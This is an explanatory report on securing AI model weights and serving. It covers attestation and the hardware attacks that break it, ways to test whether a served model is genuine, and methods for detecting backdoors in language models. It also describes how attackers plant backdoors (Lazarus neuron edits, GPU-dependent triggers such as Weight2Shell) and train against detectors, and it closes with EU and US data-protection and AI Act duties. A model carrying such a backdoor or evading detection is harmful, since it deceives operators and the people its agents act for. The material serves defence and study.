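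In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company also keeps a permanent record of the Google hardware in use there. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires evidence based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing key would not be enough to fake the evidence. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

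Other companies are adopting similar designs. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026 and plans to publish the full serving software for auditors. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal from the company OPAQUE to tie weights to approved machines, though its public demonstration used artificial evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

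Attestation can show which software is running, but the software may still have flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on the provider NEAR AI between 6 and 8 November 2026. NEAR's inference server had a function for replacing the model's weights while the server was running. The function could also execute incoming data as code, and NEAR had not protected it with a password. A second flaw let an outsider reach the function and run malicious code inside the protected environment. Volunteer auditors had noticed the missing password in August.

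Another provider, Phala, suffered a breach after leaving a server in a developer mode that bypassed its protections. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software that both companies' systems rely on.

The connection between the user and the server can also be vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on attacks in which a user's device checks a genuine server but sends its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

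### Attacks on the trusted hardware

An attacker who steals the key that signs attestation reports can produce a valid report for software that isn't running. Researchers did this in the 2025 TEE.fail attack with an interposer, a device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the memory encryption in current processors always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. The researchers recorded these repetitions and used them to work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's protected environment.

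In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that blocks chosen data from reaching memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel machines. The device takes minutes to install, but The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attacker also needs control of the server's software.

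Two other attacks on AMD processors did not need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret that one processor family uses to derive its attestation keys. In *Mior* (2026), the attacker redirects the processor's internal data traffic while the machine sets up its memory protections, which leaves those protections incomplete.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Result |
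|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | An interposer on DDR5 memory | Stolen attestation keys on Intel machines |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | May 2026 | Software access to the host | Stolen root secret on AMD's EPYC Milan processors |
| *Mior* | September 2026 | Control of the host's software | Access to protected AMD memory and forged reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | An interposer on DDR5 memory and control of the host's software | Forged reports on Intel machines |

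Intel and AMD both replied to TEE.fail that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope. In response to earlier interposer attacks, Intel suggests that data-centre owners could prove during attestation which machines they control. A user could then refuse a machine in an unknown location.

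This would protect users against someone who buys a server and attacks it at home. It would help much less against a dishonest data-centre operator, who has physical access to the machines and controls their software. Attestation is supposed to protect users from that operator too. The software-only attacks also threaten machines in well-guarded buildings, because an intruder who takes over the host's software may not need to enter the building.

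### Testing a model through its answers

A customer who receives no attestation report can still test the model's answers. For an open-weight model, the customer can run a genuine copy and send the same prompts to the copy and to the service. Individual answers vary by chance, so the test has to compare how often different answers appear from each.

Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 40% of cases when asked for a random digit, and a substitute picks it in 30%. About 240 answers are enough to detect the substitute 95% of the time while wrongly accusing an honest provider 5% of the time. Tests that use whole answers to many prompts can work with fewer answers per prompt. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used an average of ten answers per prompt and had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of altered model. They also tested 31 commercial services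 that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A difference does not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model or used different settings.

Small edits are much harder to detect. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight ordinary prompts, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered models' next-token probabilities was 0.000015. This number is also the average amount of evidence that each token provides, measured as the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For evidence of 20 to 1, a tester would need

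ln 20 ÷ 0.000015 ≈ 200,000 tokens

even if they knew exactly how the edit had changed the probabilities. A prompt containing the trigger could reveal the backdoor at once, but the tester doesn't know the trigger.

A dishonest provider might recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so tests should look like ordinary use. For a closed model, customers have no genuine copy to compare with. They can repeat old prompts to see whether the service has changed, but a change might be an official update.

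### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular set of weights. It first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running the committed weights on the customer's question gives that answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

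Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That delay is too long for a chatbot but might be acceptable for occasional audits or a disputed medical decision. The customer also needs evidence that the commitment matches the approved checkpoint, since a provider could commit to an altered model and validly prove that the answers came from it.

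Signing each answer takes much less computation, but an ordinary signature only records the provider's claim about which model it used. In a draft internet standard that would add such signatures, Sharif reported finding no production system that tied each output to a specific model version and its training data.

### Controlling who can change the weights

All these checks compare a model with an approved version, so they fail if someone can secretly change which version counts as approved. An employee who can both edit the weights and sign the result can give an altered model a valid signature. Maruseac described insider sabotage during training, in which interns damaged other interns' checkpoints and the victims' training then restarted from the damaged files.

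Developers can reduce this risk by separating duties. One team trains the model, and another tests it and records the hash of the exact checkpoint it tested. The deployment system then accepts only that hash, after two people who didn't train the model have approved it. The approvers can't read billions of weights, so they should compare the hash with the test record before approving. The two-person requirement fails if one person controls both approvers' accounts.

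Existing software can enforce parts of this process. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) describes in-toto, which lets a project specify who may perform each step, and The Update Framework, which lets a site assign packages to particular signing keys. On Kaggle, the signing system let only authorised users sign for an organisation. Sigstore also divided responsibility for its most important keys, and Nesbitt notes that five keyholders signed its root of trust in 2021.

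The developer should also log every change to the weights, along with who made it, who approved it, and the old and new hashes of the weights. If each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, nobody can alter an old entry without changing the hashes in all later entries. An administrator could still rewrite the entire log, so someone outside that administrator's control should keep a copy. The same rules need to cover functions that replace weights on a running server, such as the one NEAR AI left without a password.

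### Authentic models can still be harmful

If poisoned training data gave a model a backdoor before its developer approved it, the model will pass every one of these checks.

Repeating a compression has a similar limit, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that behave normally until someone compresses them. An honest publisher may then produce a harmful copy by following the usual procedure, and anyone who repeats it will get the same file. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this attack. Finding it requires testing how the compressed model behaves or examining its weights for signs of a hidden change.

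## Can a hidden change be found in a model of unknown origin?

A clinic that downloads a fine-tuned model from an unknown publisher may have no signature it trusts and no record of how the publisher made the model. It then has to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal a backdoor, because it affects the output only when the input contains the trigger, and test questions almost never do. Trying random phrases is seldom practical either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Contestants had the complete weights, but zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that sending the models a wide range of prompts did not work well.

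The search is somewhat easier than these numbers suggest, because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. Microsoft found that a fragment such as "DEPLO" can activate a backdoor whose trigger is "DEPLOYMENT", and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger can also activate a backdoor.

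### Comparison with a trusted original

An examiner who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model, which makes small edits easy to spot. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2 hardly changed the model's ordinary answers, but one row of weights had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes weights, so it can be mistaken for tampering. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on poisoned examples and another on harmless ones. Both kinds of training changed 196 blocks of weights, and the largest outliers were 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations. The detection rule flagged both copies.

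One solution is to work out what the change does and compare that with what the customer ordered. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small model to write code. In some copies, a trigger made the code send its web requests to a different address. A script listed the words that the weight changes affected most, and a language model compared the list with a short description of the intended update. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description allowed the change of address, the language model flagged only one of the 47.

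The method found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. A check that needed less compute ran the original and updated models on six sample tasks and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. Given that list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Reading the weights therefore had no clear advantage over running the model.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to read the trigger itself from the weight changes. The method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore also fine-tuned a few clean copies and computed, for each token,

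z = (score in the suspect model − average score in the clean copies) ÷ standard deviation in the clean copies

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z was "ledger". In tests on two small models, the top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

### Searching for odd weights

Without an original model for comparison, an examiner can look for weights that are unusual compared with the rest of the same model. Zeng and colleagues built such a detector for their own attack, Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons in the last layer. Each neuron in that layer has three sets of weights. Two determine when it responds, and the third determines which tokens it makes more likely.

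A rewritten neuron has to overpower the rest of the model when the trigger appears, so its weights can't all be small. If the attacker uses one neuron for each token of the hidden command, Zeng and colleagues prove that every rewritten neuron satisfies

‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖d‖ ≥ γ ÷ √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴)

Here g, u and d are the neuron's three sets of weights, ‖ ‖ means length, and γ measures how strongly the neurons push the model towards the command. The command has P tokens, and h₁ to h_P are the last layer's inputs just before each token.

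The detector combines five measurements. Two detect neurons whose three sets of weights are all unusually large or small. The others detect features of the attack's design, such as a neuron that mainly promotes a single token. Zeng and colleagues fitted the detector to 151 checkpoints and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 23% at the 95% confidence level.

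Even a false-positive rate of 9.7% is far too high for screening a model-sharing site. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 has been edited, and the site scans 100,000. The detector would flag about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged checkpoints would have been edited.

Zeng and colleagues also gave 217 checkpoints, one at a time, to two AI models that could inspect each checkpoint's weights and run it. These auditors raised fewer false alarms but missed more edits.

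| Examiner | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Real alarms if one checkpoint in 1,000 is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 3% |

Astra gave no verdict on any of the other 102 clean checkpoints, so it could not clear a model for use. Opus cleared 96 clean checkpoints but also 47 edited ones. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and one kind of attack, so these results don't show how well either approach would find a different backdoor.

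Weight searches are fast, but they also seem to work much less well on large, complex models. This was one conclusion of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that tested detectors for several years. The programme also found "natural" trojans, accidental shortcuts that a model learns from its training data. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a backdoor, and it can confuse a detector because nobody planted it.

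### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach is to work backwards from the model to the phrase that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, though it takes much more computation than weight analysis.

Microsoft's scanner for language models relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the poisoned examples it learned from. The scanner prompts the model with markers from the model's chat template and collects the text it produces. It then searches that text for recurring phrases and tests each one for two signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers. Khilar cites a result in which it detected 36 backdoored models out of 41, with no false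 positives.

The scanner needs the model's weights but not a clean original to compare them with. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when the response was insecure code, which varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

A trigger can also be defined by meaning instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about fictional series such as *Harry Potter*. Only one of 512 passages sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

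Direct edits may leave little memorised text to find. In Tanveer's version of the leak test, a model trained on poisoned data produced the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 samples but never produced the trigger. A model with a directly edited backdoor produced neither the phrase nor the trigger.

### Internal activity and pruning

An operator can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. This doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, but it can catch the backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that recognised when test models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. It warns that the classifiers might fail on another family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

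A model's internal features can reveal a trigger without controlling its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

An examiner can try to disable a backdoor without finding it by pruning the model. The examiner runs ordinary text through the model and sets the weights of the least active neurons to zero, assuming that the backdoor uses them. In Tanveer's tests, removing 1% of these neurons disabled a backdoor in a Llama model but not the one in Phi-2. Removing 5% disabled that one too. Heavier pruning is more likely to damage the model's ordinary abilities, and the examiner can't confirm that the backdoor is gone without knowing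 the trigger.

Restoring the original weights where a detector found the trace may not remove the backdoor either. When Khilar did this, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

### Neural Sentinel

Tanveer's Neural Sentinel, published in November 2026, combines several of these methods. It inserts rare tokens into different prompts, records the model's internal activity, and searches the output for requests, such as to run a program or download a file, without carrying them out. It can also compare the model's weights with those of the original, if available. It labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds such a request in a realistic context, and "suspicious" if it finds weaker evidence.

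Tanveer tested the method on 22 models, five of which had been altered. It classed four of the altered models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. An operator who rejected the suspicious models as well as the backdoored ones would have none left to use, but accepting all the suspicious ones would mean installing a backdoor.

Tanveer refined the scanner's rules while looking at some of these models, and some of the altered models were related to each other, so the results don't measure how well the scanner would perform on new models. Even if all 22 models had been unrelated and new to Tanveer, the same counts would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 34% or a false-positive rate as high as 16%, each at the 95% confidence level.

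A small set can still show that a method can find useful evidence. In one altered model, Neural Sentinel identified a token that made the model ask to open Notepad, which an investigator can confirm by repeating the prompt. A small set can also expose faults in the scanner. An early version flagged a harmless tutorial on text encoding, so Tanveer changed the rules.

### Attackers who know the detector

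An attacker who knows what a detector measures can try to keep that measurement normal. Khilar did this by adding the detector's score to the training loss. The detector then missed the trigger in all eight models, although the backdoors worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the detector examined. A better way of combining the scores might therefore recover it, but an attacker could then train against that as well.

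The Lazarus detector may have a similar weakness. If an attacker spreads the hidden command over N neurons, the guaranteed minimum for the most conspicuous neuron falls in proportion to 1/N. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether spreading the command would defeat their detector.

Evading detection can make a backdoor harder to plant. Tanveer tried to plant backdoors while keeping the weight changes below the detection limits, and none of the nine completed attempts produced the exact target output. Training was limited in these attempts, so an attacker who trained for longer might succeed.

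Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that, for certain kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights will reveal. The proofs don't cover every way of making a backdoor. One paper that Khilar cites argues that poisoned training data can't create a backdoor this well hidden, because training can install only triggers that are learnable.

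### The same weights on different hardware

An audit can also fail because the examiner runs the model on the wrong machine. Different GPUs add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding makes the totals differ slightly. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 0.99999905.

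An attacker can use differences in how GPUs compute to create a backdoor in an image classifier. The attacker first adjusts the model until a chosen image is almost exactly on the border between two categories. They then reorder some of the weights or flip a few bits until one GPU puts the image in the first category and another GPU puts it in the second. This succeeded at least 94% of the time for nearly every pair of GPUs tested, and the models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The attack worked in all three number formats tested, but it became ineffective with more than about four chosen images in one model.

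*Weight2Shell*, published by the security company CertiK in November 2026, demonstrated a similar effect in a language model that controlled a coding agent. When the model ran on a Mac, the greeting "hello Mr Andersen" made the agent open the Calculator program. On an A100, the model only replied politely to the same greeting, although the two weight files had identical hashes. The two systems handle very small numbers differently. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰ in a 16-bit format, the Mac returned zero and the A100 returned the correct answer. An examiner using the A100 could therefore have typed the exact trigger without detecting the hidden behavior.

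The number format of the weights can also affect whether a test finds a backdoor. In Tanveer's tests, rounding the weights to 8-bit precision stopped three working backdoors from producing their exact target output. Finding no backdoor in a compressed copy is therefore weak evidence that the full-precision model has none.

CertiK advises auditing a model in the environment where it will run. This means using the same type of processor, number format and server software, and repeating the audit when any of them changes. An operator with several types of GPU has to test the model on each one. A single step of further training on clean data left at most 6% of Möller and colleagues' backdoors working, but this training also changes the model file, so its hash no longer matches the publisher's.

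### Limiting what an altered model can do

An operator who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage. Tanveer points out that a model which writes a command has not yet carried it out, so the software around the model can still reject it or ask a person first. Zeng and colleagues recommend limited permissions, approval of consequential actions, and logs, but did not measure the overhead of these measures. All three mainly restrain agents and do much less about a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose, because the harm there comes from someone believing the answer.

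Limited permissions work even if nobody notices the attack, but they can't block actions that the agent's job requires. An agent that can reach only a clinic's appointment system could still cancel every appointment. Staff also have to decide which permissions each task needs and update them when the tasks change.

Requiring a person's approval can stop a harmful action that the agent's permissions allow. The clinic might let the agent move one appointment on its own but require approval to cancel many at once or send data outside the clinic. Approval delays the work and takes staff time. If an agent issues 200 commands a day and each check takes 30 seconds, approving all of them takes 100 minutes. People who approve hundreds of harmless commands may also stop reading them carefully, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

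Logs of commands, file changes and network connections can show what happened and help the operator stop a second harmful action, but they don't prevent the first. The agent must not be able to edit them, or a hidden command could make it erase the evidence. Someone also has to review the logs or maintain software that raises alerts. Because the logs can contain patients' words, the clinic has to protect them as carefully as the medical records.

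## When does the law treat a model as personal data, and who must secure it?

A clinic's logs are clearly personal data because they contain patients' words, but it is less clear whether a model's weights are too. If they are, duties towards the people in the training data can extend to the model itself under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The French regulator sets out the consequences in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). If a model contains personal data, everyone who supplies or uses it must handle it lawfully, inform people, let them exercise their rights and keep the model secure. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

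The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation responsible for the data or by anyone else.

### The test in Opinion 28/2024

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data, because they hold statistical relationships between fragments of words instead of records about people. That September, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common positions, whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data.

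The European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so national regulators must judge each model separately. Personal information can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and it can still relate to a person even when it is encoded as numbers that nobody can read directly. The research the Board cited includes the extraction of training text from ChatGPT and the likelihood-ratio attack.

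A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of "direct (including probabilistic) extraction of personal data" about people in the training data and the likelihood of "obtaining, intentionally or not, such personal data from queries" are both "insignificant". This must be true for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should also consider what could happen if the model leaked or someone used it in an unplanned way.

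An output filter can therefore help only with the part of the anonymity test that concerns queries. Some models automatically fail this test. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, can't be anonymous because its purpose is to reproduce that person's data.

The requirement to protect every person is hard to meet with testing alone, because even a large random sample can miss rare leaks. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tested. It tells regulators to look at how developers chose and cleaned the data, and whether they trained the model with a method such as differential privacy. If a developer's documents don't show that its privacy measures worked, a regulator can find that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

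A company that deploys somebody else's model should also assess whether the developer trained it lawfully if the model contains personal data, for instance by finding out whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the Board thinks the earlier violation should not affect later use.

### The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another

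In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) included this view in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a post by the law firm Sidley, the consultation ran until 30 October and the Board was then to consider the comments and adopt a final version, so details of the July text may change.

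Suppose a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts from patient records, and the extracts alone don't identify anyone. They are still personal data for the hospital, because it can connect them to patients. They may be anonymous for the institute if it has no realistic way to do the same. A contractor that analyses the extracts on the hospital's behalf can't treat them as anonymous on that basis, because under the guidelines its position depends on what the hospital can do. Otherwise, the hospital could escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

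The court also limited how far an organisation that collects data can rely on the relative view. The SRB argued that it didn't have to tell people about a recipient that couldn't identify them from their data. The court rejected this because the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the data was personal for the SRB.

For models, the relative view favours developers who keep the weights private. Published weights can reach people with very different skills and resources, and the EDPB says the relevant people can include investigative journalists and cybercriminals. If a recipient is reasonably likely to be able to identify someone, the data can also become personal for the organisation that passes it on. A licence that forbids extracting personal data isn't enough to prevent this, because the EDPB accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical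 protection.

The Board expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and agents have already identified forum users from their posts for a few dollars each. A model that was anonymous on release could therefore become personal data later, when its developer can no longer recall the copies.

### Three criteria for anonymous data

The draft guidelines replace a test from 2014 with three updated criteria.

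| Criterion | When data meets it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of facts belongs to one person | Only one patient has a particular ZIP code, sex and date of birth |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the records to other data about the same people | A voter list supplies the names missing from hospital records |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | The data reveals that Alex belongs to a rowing club |

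Data is anonymous if it meets all three criteria. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis to see whether someone could actually single out a person and treat them differently.

The inference criterion is the most relevant to models, since weights don't usually contain separate records. The Board gives the example of prompting a model with facts about a person to obtain new ones, and also counts membership inference. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the data being tested, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the population. A bank can therefore use anonymous loan records to predict that a new applicant won't repay, without making the records personal data about the applicant.

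In a footnote, the EDPB describes a way to check whether an inference about a person depends on that person's data. The check compares the supposedly anonymous result produced from the original dataset with the result the same process produces when everything about that person is removed. If the inference works in the same way from both results, it comes from information about the population and not from the person's records. The warfarin model would probably pass this check, but Stable Diffusion would fail it for the photograph it reproduced.

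Differential privacy uses the same comparison but sets a numerical limit on the difference. Suppose models trained without John's records give his correct diagnosis in 5% of attempts, because the illness is common. If the training process has an ε of 0.1 for all his records together, adding them can raise that figure to at most 5% × e^0.1, or about 5.5%, plus δ. With ε = 2, the limit is about 37%, plus δ. A small ε therefore comes close to guaranteeing that a model passes the Board's check, while a larger one could still allow a meaningful inference.

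The footnote sets no numerical limit on the difference, but it requires removing everything about John. A guarantee for each text sequence, like VaultGemma's, may therefore not be enough if John appears in several sequences.

Data fails the inference criterion if an attack succeeds against even one person, but only if the attacker can be reasonably confident of the answer. In one of the Board's examples, someone correctly infers one employee's salary, but the data still passes because they can't tell which of the inferred salaries is right.

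### The French method

CNIL published its method for developers in January 2026. A developer that trained a model on personal data first looks for signs that the model may have memorised some of it. These include names or exact birth dates in the data, unusual or repeated records, a model that is large for the amount of data, overfitting, and training without differential privacy. The experiments on memorisation support this list, though no single sign is reliable. CNIL says a developer may still need to test the model even if it shows none of these signs.

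In most cases, the developer must then attack the model, starting with the easiest methods. In CNIL's example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports with the patients' names removed. Simple prompts recover personal details from the public text. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract, or try more difficult attacks to find out whether the reports are better protected. The PANAME project is developing software for tests like these.

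A model that falls under the GDPR may still be usable in a system that keeps personal data from getting out. The provider must make the weights unreachable, and can also restrict access and filter the answers. It must then test the whole system with attacks. If extraction is sufficiently unlikely, using the system may fall outside the GDPR, although the model inside it does not. This option isn't available for published weights. The attack on ChatGPT showed that filters and similar safeguards need sceptical testing even for hosted models. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type in.

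If someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer considered anonymous, the developer may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours and, if the risk is high, tell the people affected. CNIL can require the developer to retrain or delete the model. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and an unforeseeable new attack made the extraction possible.

### The proposed change to the definition

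In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal data just because someone could use it to identify a person, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. This could have made it easier for a developer to argue that a model was anonymous in its own hands. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

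The member states rejected the new definition. Their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition but adds wording on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. The existing definition applies until the institutions agree on a change.

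### Security duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes security duties whether or not a model contains personal data. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or access to essential services, must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their behaviour. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists attacks that these systems' security measures should address, including poisoned data, poisoned models, hostile inputs and breaches of confidentiality. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, also lists membership inference. Providers may choose their own measures, as long as these suit the risks.

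Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, test the model against attacks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Covered by the security duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
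| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The first date comes from the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)*. The other two come from a July 2026 amendment, which the law firm Cuatrecasas calls a significant postponement in its post *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until December 2027, a bank that uses a model to score loan applications therefore has no security duty under Article 15. It must still protect the applicants' data under the GDPR, but that duty doesn't cover every way someone might tamper with the model.

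### California and NIST

California takes a similar approach to the EU. Since January 2025, its consumer privacy law has recognised that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. This resembles the part of the EDPB's test that concerns queries, but the EDPB's test also covers extraction directly from the weights.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, names security and privacy among the qualities of trustworthy AI. Following it is voluntary, and organisations decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The framework can help a company organise its work at any time, but the AI Act makes some of that work compulsory from a fixed date.

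### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties for the modified version. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A company also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. For example, a lender that fine-tunes a general chatbot to score loan applications becomes responsible for securing the result. The original provider generally has to give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

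A different rule applies to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies one counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most fine-tuning uses far less. Computation is also a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, as the Lazarus backdoor showed.

Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides why and how to use the personal data. A clinic that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its patients' notes makes that decision for the notes, so it should assess whether the new model is anonymous. It can't rely on the original developer's assessment, which didn't cover the notes.

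Providers and deployers of a high-risk system keep their duties even if an intruder secretly alters it. According to CNIL, the AI Act requires providers to monitor these systems after selling them and deployers to report the risks they find. A clinic that discovers an altered model in such a system must therefore report the incident, even if it reloads the original.
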